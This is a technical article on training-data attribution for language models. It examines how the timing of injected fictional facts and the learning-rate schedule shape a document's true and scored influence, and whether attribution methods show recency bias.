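# Injection timing, learning-rate schedules and recency bias in training-data attribution

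## Background: training order, learning rates and attribution scores

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. For a language model, the behaviour might be the answer to a factual question, and the examples are the training documents, which often number many millions. Researchers test attribution methods by planting invented facts in the training data and checking whether a method finds the documents that contain them. Training order complicates this test because a language model trains on its documents in sequence, and a document's position affects how much of it the finished model retains. Position may also affect the document's attribution score, and not necessarily in the same way.

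### A training step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of about 4.6, 1 in 2 gives about 0.7, and certainty gives zero.

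The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. One training step takes a batch of text, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and makes the move:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters before step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the update. AdamW, the most common update rule for language models, blends the gradient with recent ones and rescales it, then multiplies the result by the learning rate.

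Training batches are large, so one document makes up very little of each. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The stage had 23,852 steps, each on roughly two million tokens. At the end of the stage, the tokens of a document that had appeared once were, on average, about 2% more probable than if it had not appeared. An attribution method has to detect effects of about this size.

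Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. The Pythia models, a family built for research on training, have 154 checkpoints per run. According to *PolyPythias* (2025), these are at step 0, at doubling intervals up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Researchers can examine the model at each checkpoint, but they have to infer or recompute what happened in between.

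### One pass, in a fixed order

Pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, has mostly used each document about once. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) links this practice to the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for how much text a model of a given size should train on, and to the abundance of web text. There was little reason to repeat documents while new ones were plentiful. The count is approximate because web collections contain near-copies and many separately written pages state the same fact.

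Single-pass training is becoming less common because the supply of good text is growing more slowly than the models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones only after four or five passes in short runs, and after about ten in the longest runs tested. The effect of a document's timing is harder to isolate in a multi-pass run because the document has several positions in the sequence, rather than the single position and learning rate it has in a single-pass run.

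The training order is usually reproducible. Training software shuffles the documents with a random-number generator, and the same starting number, or seed, gives the same shuffle. *Pythia* (2023) provides a script that reads out the contents of the batch at every step. *SwaFlow* (2026), a more recent open suite, includes code that retrieves the documents used for any step or checkpoint. With tools like these, a researcher can replace one chunk of text at a chosen step, leave the rest of the sequence unchanged, and train again.

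### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate changes during a run according to a schedule. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a short rise from zero to a peak, because large steps from random starting values can make training unstable. They differ mainly in how the rate falls after the peak. The table gives the learning rate after warmup as a percentage of its peak.

| Schedule | 10% of run | 50% | 90% | 100% |
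|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine, down to a tenth of the peak | 98 | 55 | 12 | 10 |
| Linear to zero | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant, sudden drop to 1% at 70% of the run | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant, gradual decay over the last quarter | 100 | 100 | 23 | 1 |

The cosine row follows the formula in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). If $s$ is the fraction of the run completed after warmup, the rate is

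$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})(1 + \cos \pi s)$$

The last row uses the settings in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The learning rate warmed up over the first 200 billion tokens, 1% of the run, and decayed over the final 5 trillion.

For years, the default learning-rate schedule was cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) lists GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama, Llama 2 and Pythia among the models that used it, and explains why the rate should fall during training. Early on, large steps move the parameters away from their random starting values. Later, the main obstacle is noise, because each batch is only a sample of the data, and smaller steps average that noise over more batches. In the paper's experiments, linear decay to zero beat the cosine default when each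 schedule used its best peak rate.

A cosine schedule requires fixing the length of the run in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) recounts that this inflexibility led developers towards schedules that hold the rate constant and decay it only near the end. Many projects also train in stages, with a separate schedule for each. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained with a modified cosine schedule in pretraining and a linear decay in each of the next two stages. The learning rate late in training can therefore be high in one run and close to zero in another, so a report of an injection experiment is hard to interpret without the schedule.

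### What attribution is for, and why researchers invent facts

Developers want to know which data produced a behaviour so that they can act on it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses for attribution: cleaning data, selecting data, valuing data and diagnosing models. *TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021), a post on an early method that compares gradients at saved checkpoints, gives a small example from Google's voice assistant. For the request "disable my alarm", the training example that most strongly opposed the correct interpretation was "disable my timer", spoken while an alarm was active. Users were apparently mixing up the two words, and the attribution score revealed this.

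A document can state a fact clearly and still have had little effect on whether the model learned it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the causes of a model's answer, from corroborative attribution, which looks for documents that support the answer. They add that removing a document and giving it more weight are different interventions, so an estimate of one's effect does not justify conclusions about the other's.

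*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) compared its gradient-based attribution method, TrackStar, with plain word matching. Each method had to find the sources for a query, which consists of a prompt and its answer, such as "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" and "Paris". Word matching was better at finding documents that stated the fact, with 77% of them appearing in its top ten, against 50% for TrackStar. But when the researchers gave the model one extra training step on the retrieved documents, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer 2.2 times as much as word matching's did.

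With real facts, nobody can be certain which list is right. Dozens of pages may mention where David was born, and the only direct check, retraining the model without some of them, costs too much to do often. Invented facts remove part of this difficulty because, if a fact appears only in documents the researchers wrote, those documents must be its source. The researchers also know the step at which each document entered training.

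In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with passages about fictional entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an earlier model in the same open series, from a saved checkpoint and replaced part of a regular batch with each passage. They then tracked the probability that the model gave to the right ending of test sentences. Some of these sentences repeated the passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements.

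Even when researchers know which documents taught a model a fact, an attribution method may not find them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small, specialised set) on fictitious facts and varied the number of documents that taught each one. A well-known method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had fifty. Because the number of documents alone can determine whether a method works, a test of timing has to keep that number equal for early and late facts.

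The researchers know which document taught an injected fact and when, but to test the effect of timing they also need to know how much that document still matters to the final model, which they do not yet know.

### One fact at two positions

In an example experiment, a model trains for 100,000 steps with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, and its training data includes a short passage about the Martian government. The passage enters training at step 20,000 in one version of the experiment and at step 95,000 in another, with everything else unchanged. After training, the researchers give the final model a prompt about Zorgon, and an attribution method scores every training document for its contribution to the answer. The researchers then rank the documents by score and check the passage's position.

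The two versions differ in both the learning rate and the amount of training that follows. At step 20,000, the learning rate is 80% of its peak and 80,000 steps remain. At step 95,000, it is 5% of its peak and 5,000 steps remain. For a gradient of the same size, the early passage moves the parameters about sixteen times as far, but it is also followed by 75,000 more steps that could erode its effect. Under the cosine schedule in the table, the ratio is about nine. Under a constant learning rate, it is one, and the two positions differ only in the amount of later training.

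Suppose the passage ranks third when it appears late in training and four-hundredth when it appears early. The passage may have contributed more to the answer when it appeared late, so the difference in rank alone does not show that the method is biased toward recent documents.

A fair judgement requires many comparable facts, assigned at random to positions throughout the run, and two curves. The true timing profile plots the real effect of such an example on the final model against the step at which it entered training. For a single example at a single step, the exact effect is the change in final loss from removing the example at that step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. Deng and colleagues call this the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. The scored timing profile plots the average score an attribution method gives such examples against the same steps.

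Recency bias is the gap between the two curves in one direction: the scored profile favours late examples more than the true profile does. Scores have no natural unit, so it is the shapes that matter. Write $E$ for the average real effect and $S$ for the average score at a given position, both positive. A method shows recency bias between the two positions if

$$\frac{S(95\%)}{S(20\%)} > \frac{E(95\%)}{E(20\%)}$$

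Suppose late facts have 1.5 times the effect of early ones. A method that scores them 1.5 times as high has no bias, even though its scores rise towards the end of the run. A method that scores them three times as high has a twofold recency bias, and one that gives both groups the same score undervalues the late facts.

### Late examples may really count for more

An example's true influence on the final model could rise or fall with its position in training, since a high learning rate favours early examples and a short remaining run favours late ones. In *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorisation, models trained on the inserted passages only early in the run had memorised them less well by the end than models trained on them late. Banaei and colleagues got a different result with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. Early documents had a larger initial effect, of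 which about a fifth remained at the end of training, while the last documents had a smaller initial effect, of which about four fifths remained. These differences nearly cancelled, so the final effect hardly depended on timing. They warn that another schedule would not give the same cancellation.

Experiments on where to put valuable data support the warning. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a fixed amount of mathematical text helped most at the very end of training when the learning rate stayed constant. When the rate decayed throughout, the text helped more if it came earlier, mixed with ordinary text. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tried code at ten successive positions under the sudden-drop schedule from the table, and the best position came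 before the drop. These studies measured the benefit of whole blocks of data, so they are only indirect evidence about a single fact, but they make it unsafe to assume any one shape for the true profile. Scores that climb steeply towards the end might be correct for the *Hubble* models but would show a recency bias on the OLMo 2 run.

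## Calculating what one training step leaves in the final model

The true timing profile depends on how far an example moves the parameters and how much of that change remains at the end of training. A short calculation approximates both and shows why the profile can peak at the start of a run, at the end, or in between.

### Removing one example from one step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They compared the real training run with a hypothetical one that omits a training example's gradient at every step where the example occurs, which is one step in a single-pass run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect for one chosen step, which also covers examples that occur more than once.

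Suppose example $z$ is one of $B$ examples in the batch at step $s$, and write $\nabla \ell(z;\theta_s)$ for the gradient of its loss at the parameters of that moment. The second run takes the step

$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s\left(g_s - \tfrac{1}{B}\nabla \ell(z;\theta_s)\right)$$

and then follows the ordinary update rule from its own, slightly different, parameters. If training ends after $T$ steps, the effect on a query $q$ is

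$$\Delta_s = \ell(q;\theta'_T) - \ell(q;\theta_T)$$

A positive value means that the query's loss would have been higher without the example, so the example helped.

Researchers can measure this directly only on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test with GPT-2 small and 1,024 training sequences, in which the researchers removed 50 sequences, one at a time. Each removal shrank one batch from eight sequences to seven and left the later batches unchanged. Repeating the comparison with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs.

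The more familiar leave-one-out effect comes from deleting a document from the whole dataset and retraining. This removes every copy of the document. Unless the software keeps the other documents in place, it also changes the later batches, so the difference in loss includes the effect of a new training order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that the same data could produce. Deleting one example shifts this distribution so little that detecting the shift takes many runs.

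Holding the order fixed avoids that noise, but the result describes only one run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlation between runs was never above 0.09. Because one fact's effect in one run is a poor guide to its effect in another, a timing profile needs an average over many facts.

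The definition also holds all later data fixed. This suits pretraining, where the text does not depend on the model, better than reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour determines what it trains on next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives an example in which an observation's effect changes sign when the later data can change.

### Why influence functions give identical texts identical scores

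Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example with much less computation, and they need only the final model. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought them from statistics into machine learning. Influence functions estimate how the best-fitting parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less in the total loss.

That estimate requires the curvature of the loss. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, written $H$, describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. It is a square table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the gradient changes as parameter $j$ increases. A small move changes the slope a lot in a direction of high curvature and hardly at all in a direction of low curvature.

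With $N$ training examples, the estimated change in the query's loss from removing $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell(q;\theta_T)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_T)$$

Both gradients and the Hessian are evaluated at the final parameters $\theta_T$. The formula doesn't include the step at which the model saw $z$ or the learning rate at that step. If the same passage appears at steps 20,000 and 95,000, both copies must therefore get the same score, as Wang and colleagues point out.

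If the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, the route there makes no difference to the final model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a similar result that doesn't require a single lowest point. If training samples the examples repeatedly at random, with suitably shrinking learning rates, and settles into a local minimum, the effect calculated by following the whole run converges to the influence function, plus a part along flat directions that depends on the run's history. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90% late in training.

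A language model that sees each document once and stops well short of a minimum does not meet these conditions. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model trained on one dataset and then on another. Computing influence functions on the combined data means assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the second stage of training may have undone part of the first.

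An influence function's formula does not include a text's position in training, but its average score can still vary with position in an injection test because the facts injected at each position are different texts. A passage's gradient tends to shrink as the model assigns higher probability to its wording. If the final model predicts late facts better than early ones, their gradients will differ in size, so the average score may differ too.

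### Following a small change to the end of training

An unrolled estimate accounts for when an example appeared in training by tracking the effect of removing it through every later update. The derivation for plain gradient descent has four steps.

1. **The initial difference.** Subtracting the real step $s$ from the hypothetical one gives the difference between the two sets of parameters, $\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla \ell(z;\theta_s)$. It is proportional to the learning rate at step $s$.
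2. **One later update.** At step $t$, both runs use the same batch, but their parameters differ by $\delta_t$. To a first approximation, their gradients therefore differ by $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. Each run subtracts $\eta_t$ times its own gradient, which leaves $\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
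3. **All later updates.** Repeating this up to the last step multiplies the initial difference by one such factor per update.
4. **The query.** The final difference in parameters, multiplied by the slope of the query's loss, gives the change in that loss.

Together these steps give

$$\Delta_s \approx \frac{\eta_s}{B}\;\nabla \ell(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla \ell(z;\theta_s)$$

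with the latest factor on the left of the product. Hara and colleagues derived this formula, and for examples that occur several times they add up the contributions of the separate steps. Most of the later work on unrolled estimates concerns making the long product affordable.

The same product appears without approximation in classical problems. In *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression* (2025), the noise from one step reaches the final solution multiplied by that step's learning rate and by one factor for each later step. The second step of the derivation is exact there because the curvature is constant.

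In a one-parameter model with a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies the difference by 0.8, so ten updates leave about 11% of it. With no curvature, the factor is 1 and the difference stays the same size. With a curvature of −2, the factor is 1.2 and the difference grows about sixfold in ten updates.

The difference between the two runs can shrink even if the model has not forgotten the example, because the run without it may learn the same thing from later text. Wang and colleagues show this by approximating the Hessian with the gradients of the later examples. Under this approximation, each later example reduces an earlier one's effect to the extent that their gradients overlap. In their illustration, an early document about quantum computing loses more of its influence if many similar documents follow than if few do. If an invented fact appears only once, the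 run without it cannot learn it from later text, so the fact's effect may last longer than that of a common fact seen at the same step.

### Early steps are larger, but more training follows them

Under a decaying schedule, the factor $\eta_s$ in the formula favours early examples, and the product usually favours late ones. A simplified run shows how the two combine. Suppose that the gradients of the example and the query lie along one direction, that the curvature $h$ in that direction is constant, and that the example's gradient has the same size whenever the model sees it. Let $\eta$ be the peak learning rate and $r$ the share of the run still to come, so that $r$ is 1 at the start and 0 at the end. The shape of the profile then depends only on the schedule and on one number:

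$$a = h\,\eta\,T$$

This is the curvature times the peak rate times the number of steps.

**Constant rate.** There are $rT$ updates left, and each multiplies the effect by $1-\eta h$. When $\eta h$ is small, the result is close to

$$(1-\eta h)^{rT} \approx e^{-ar}$$

All examples start with the same effect, so the last one counts most.

**Linear decay to zero.** The learning rate when the model sees the example is $\eta r$. The learning rates of all later steps add up to the area of a triangle with base $rT$ and height $\eta r$, which is $\eta T r^2/2$. The share of the effect that survives is therefore $e^{-ar^2/2}$, and the final effect is proportional to

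$$r\,e^{-ar^2/2}$$

Its derivative is $(1-ar^2)\,e^{-ar^2/2}$, which is zero at $r = 1/\sqrt{a}$. For $a=25$ this gives $r=0.2$, so the example 80% of the way through the run counts most. For $a=100$ the peak is at 90%, and for $a=4$ it is at the midpoint. When $a$ is 1 or less, the first example counts most.

The table gives the values for $a=25$. A step would have an effect of 1 if it were taken at the peak learning rate and later training did not reduce it.

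| Position in run | $r$ | Initial step under linear decay | Share surviving under linear decay | Final effect under linear decay | Final effect under constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.020 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.969 | 0.048 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.121 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.000004 |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 | 0.00000000001 |

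Under linear decay, an example seen at 50% of the run has almost the same effect on the final model as one seen at 98%. The earlier example causes a large change, but most of it disappears by the end of training, whereas the later example's small change remains almost entirely.

Whether an early or a late passage has more effect on the final model depends on the value of $a$ as well as the schedule. In the earlier Martian government example, the two positions were 20% and 95% of the way through a run with linear decay. With $a=25$, the late passage has about 180 times the effect of the early one. With $a=1$, the early passage has about 12 times the effect of the late one. The two effects are equal when $a$ is about 8.7.

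*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* uses a fuller model of this kind, with many directions and noisy gradients, to study when in training to use a fixed amount of specialised data. The model reproduces the dependence on the learning-rate schedule found in the paper's experiments. If the learning rate decays and the run is long enough, then under some further assumptions the optimal plan is to start with ordinary data, move to a mixture and finish with only specialised data.

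A real example's gradient also spreads over many directions. Bae and colleagues show that, over a stretch of training, the surviving share in each direction falls exponentially with its curvature, so training quickly erases changes in high-curvature directions and largely preserves the others. The profile is then a sum of many curves with different values of $a$, and the sum can look unlike any of them. For instance, if the weight on each value of $a$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{a}$, the profile under linear decay is completely flat:

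$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{a}}\; r\,e^{-ar^2/2}\,da = \sqrt{2\pi}$$

This may explain why Banaei and colleagues found that the final effect hardly depended on timing in OLMo 2 1B, but confirming it would require measuring the curvatures. With the same weights, a constant learning rate gives $\sqrt{\pi/r}$, which rises towards the end of the run. That agrees with their warning that another schedule would not produce the same cancellation.

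### What the simple model leaves out

The simplified run assumes that a passage has the same gradient whenever the model sees it. In practice, a passage about a Martian government will have a different gradient when the model has barely learned grammar than when training is nearly finished. The full formula accounts for this because it uses the gradient at step $s$, but the curves above do not.

The simplified run also assumes positive curvature, which means later training always shrinks an effect. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they traced the derivative of a held-out loss back through the training of a model with 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step over 30,518 steps. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$. The calculation overflowed, and 44.7% of the scores had no finite value.

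This does not mean that early examples had such enormous effects. When the researchers capped the derivative's growth and tested the resulting scores by removing data and retraining, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only about 0.2, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. The formula is a product of local approximations. It describes small changes well over a short stretch, but over tens of thousands of steps its predictions can diverge from the results of retraining.

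Hara and colleagues bounded the formula's error without assuming that the loss is convex, and their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Deng and colleagues measured the error in small image classifiers by retraining without individual examples. The error increased with the learning rate and with the number of training steps remaining after an example was used, so the estimates were worst for early examples.

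The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but AdamW carries information from one step to the next through its running averages. In Deng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 trained with AdamW, scores from the plain formula had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the real effects. Scores from a version that follows AdamW's updates had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84.

### A different quantity or a poor estimate

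When an attribution score disagrees with the trajectory-specific effect, there are two possible explanations. The method may be estimating that effect inaccurately, or it may be estimating something else. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate the two by specifying what an influence score is supposed to measure. A specification has three parts:

- the behaviour, such as the loss on a query;
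- the intervention, such as removing an example or changing its weight;
- the training process that follows, such as a full rerun or a single update.

If two methods differ in any of these, their exact answers can disagree, which the researchers call specification mismatch. Approximation error is the gap between a method's score and the exact value it is meant to estimate.

Their controlled comparison used logistic regression to classify pictures of clothing. The loss of this model has a single minimum, so they could calculate the reference values accurately. For each query, they ranked 1,000 training examples, changed one part of the specification and ranked them again. They repeated the comparisons on a small neural network for photographs. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

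| Part changed | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and the raw score for the answer | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and a weight change of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and a weight change of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One update and five updates | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One update and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

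In the logistic regression, agreement between removal and reweighting was 0.980 for the smallest weight change tested, and it fell as the change grew. The last row is the most relevant to timing. Re-optimisation, the process behind influence functions, gave a ranking that had almost nothing in common with the ranking from a single update, although neither was a poor estimate of its own quantity. All these comparisons started from a trained model, so they do not show how far influence functions differ from the trajectory-specific effect over a full language-model run.

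Li and colleagues then kept the specification fixed and varied the quality of the approximation. As the size of a single update grew, a first-order estimate became less accurate at ranking examples by their effect on the loss. It stayed accurate for the effect on the raw score, which changes linearly with the parameters in that model.

Earlier work had found a similar division in influence functions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split their disagreement with retraining into five parts. Three reflect a different target:

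- influence functions describe a change made from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts afresh;
- they include a term that keeps the parameters close to where they were;
- they treat an unfinished model as if it had converged.

The other two parts are true errors, which come from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly. For most of the networks tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences in target. The scores closely matched the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions roughly the same. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this effect as its target for models that have not converged.

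If the true effect in an injection test rises or falls with injection time, but an influence function gives early and late copies the same score, a more accurate Hessian will not fix the disagreement, because the formula contains no information about when the model saw the text. An unrolled estimate does account for timing, so following the optimiser more closely can improve it. Its errors are larger for early examples, but they need not create a recency bias, since overestimates and underestimates may cancel in the average score. They can still push individual early sources far down a ranking, and a test that counts only how many sources reach the top ten would then record fewer early ones.

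## Predicting retention from the optimizer's settings

The one-direction example depends on the curvature of the loss, which nobody measures over a full pretraining run. But AdamW also shrinks old updates by an amount that depends only on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. Developers choose all three before training starts, so they can estimate in advance which parts of the run the final model will retain best.

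### Parameters as an average of past updates

Weight decay pulls every parameter a little towards zero at each step. In AdamW, the pull removes a fraction $\eta_t\lambda$ of the parameter's value, where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting, typically 0.1 for language models. If $u_t$ is the smoothed and rescaled gradient, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, one step removes 0.003% of each parameter. After 10,000 steps, 74% of an old value is left, and after 100,000 steps, 5% is left.

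Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that this is the rule for an exponential moving average, a running average in which older entries count for less and less. Writing $x_t = -u_t/\lambda$ makes the average visible:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t + \eta_t\lambda\, x_t$$

The new parameters are mostly the old ones, plus a small share of the latest update. Every later step shrinks that share, so the weight of update $i$ in the final model is

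$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

These weights and the small weight left on the random starting values add up to 1. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues worked out the weights for learning rates that change during the run. An update's weight depends on its own learning rate and every later one.

At a constant learning rate, the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Dividing that number by the length of the run gives the AdamW timescale:

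$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

For a decaying schedule, $\eta$ is the peak rate. In the example above, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is about 33,000 steps, so $\tau$ is 0.33 in a run of 100,000 steps. According to *Power Lines* (2025), the best value of $\tau$ falls as training tokens per parameter increase. Well-tuned long runs therefore average over a smaller share of their data.

Under linear decay to zero, ignoring warmup, an update made when a share $r$ of the run remains has a weight proportional to

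$$r\,e^{-r^2/(2\tau)}$$

This is the curve from the one-direction example, with $1/\tau$ in place of $a$. It peaks at $r=\sqrt{\tau}$:

- For $\tau = 0.04$, the peak comes when 20% of the run remains, which is 80% of the way through.
- For $\tau = 0.3$, the peak comes when 55% remains, which is 45% of the way through.

A $\tau$ of 0.04 corresponds to the earlier case of $a=25$, where the late Martian passage far outweighed the early one. With $\tau = 0.3$, the early passage's update has about 5.5 times as much weight as the late one's. As weight decay approaches zero, the exponential factor approaches 1 and the updates' weights follow the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

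The weight $c_i$ applies to a whole update and does not measure the contribution of any particular document in the batch. It also holds all the other updates fixed, although removing a document would change them. In terms of the earlier derivation, $c_i$ includes the shrinkage from weight decay but not the shrinkage or growth from curvature.

### The training re-evaluation curve

To see whether these weights predict retention, Bergsma and colleagues ran the finished model over its own training batches in their original order. The resulting training re-evaluation curve plots the final model's loss on each batch against the step at which it saw that batch:

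$$\mathcal{L}_{re}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\theta_T)$$

Computing the curve requires no gradients or retraining. The batches are random samples from one mixture of text, so their average difficulty does not depend on their position, and the curve would be flat if the model retained them all equally. In practice, the loss on early batches is close to the loss on unseen text. The curve then dips for later batches, and it rises again if the learning rate falls close to zero before the run ends.

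The researchers computed 578 of these curves for models with between 111 million and 3.9 billion parameters. For the 610-million-parameter models, they varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately, and runs with the same $\tau$ had curves of nearly the same shape. A larger $\tau$ moved the lowest point earlier, as the weights predict. Changing how far back AdamW averages its gradients, or even turning that averaging off, had little effect on the shape.

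The weights alone did not fit the curves, so the researchers added a second factor. With $t$ now standing for the share of the run completed, and with both the curve and the weights rescaled, their predicted shape is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{re}(t) = 1 - c(t)^p\, t^m$$

A value of 1 means the model retained almost nothing specific to the batch. The parameter $m$ was fitted, while $p$ was fixed at 0.5 because its value made little difference. A large $m$ keeps the prediction near 1 for most of the run, regardless of the weights.

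Two of their comparisons show why $t^m$ is necessary. In one run, the learning rate rose and fell repeatedly. The curve dipped whenever the rate was high and returned to its baseline whenever the rate reached zero, but the early dips were much shallower than the weights implied. The other comparison used two 3.9-billion-parameter models with the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, and therefore the same weights. One started from random values and the other from a model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve followed the weights closely, but the randomly initialized model's curve followed them only near the end.

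Bergsma and colleagues attribute the difference to drift. An update lowers the loss on its batch given the parameters' values at the time. If the parameters then change a lot, as they do early in a run that starts from random values, the same update may no longer lower that loss and can even raise it. The one-direction example left this out by giving a passage the same gradient throughout training.

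The exponent $m$ follows a power law in $\tau$ and the number of tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted this power law on 111-million-parameter models and applied it unchanged to larger ones. The table's middle column gives the correlation between predicted and measured curves, and the last column the share of the variation in $m$ that the power law explained.

| Parameters | Correlation with measured curve | Variation in $m$ explained |
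|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 0.966 | 98.9% |
| 266 million | 0.975 | 97.2% |
| 610 million | 0.984 | 98.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.987 | 89.0% |
| 3.3 billion | 0.986 | 76.7% |

The predictions of $m$ got worse with scale, but the predicted curves did not. Some of the agreement does not depend on predicting $m$ for each run, since a single constant $m$ for all runs already gave a correlation of 0.841 at 610 million parameters. The rule was fitted to runs with linear decay. On cosine schedules its correlation was 0.942, and refitting raised it to 0.978. For an unfamiliar schedule, the researchers suggest training a small model with the same schedule, $\tau$ and tokens per parameter, and measuring its curve.

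Correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, but someone planning an injection test also needs to know how deep the dip will be. The dip became shallower with more tokens per parameter and with very large batches. Timing may therefore matter much more in a small model trained briefly than in a model trained for as long as commercial ones.

### What else makes old text fade

Updates from other training data, as well as weight decay, can remove what a model has learned. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) split the change in a text's loss at each AdamW step into exact contributions from every training sequence in the batch, from the running average of past gradients and from weight decay. They applied a version of this to the Pythia models, simulating one update at each saved checkpoint. For texts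 the model could recite after seeing them more than five times, updates from other data worked against memorization from about step 256 onwards, increasingly so as training continued. For texts it could recite after five or fewer occurrences, the effect of other data was close to zero on average.

Eichin and colleagues selected their rare texts because the final model could still recite them, so the group excludes rare texts that other data had overwritten. Although a fact injected once resembles the rare texts more than the repeated ones, we therefore can't infer from them that other data would not overwrite it.

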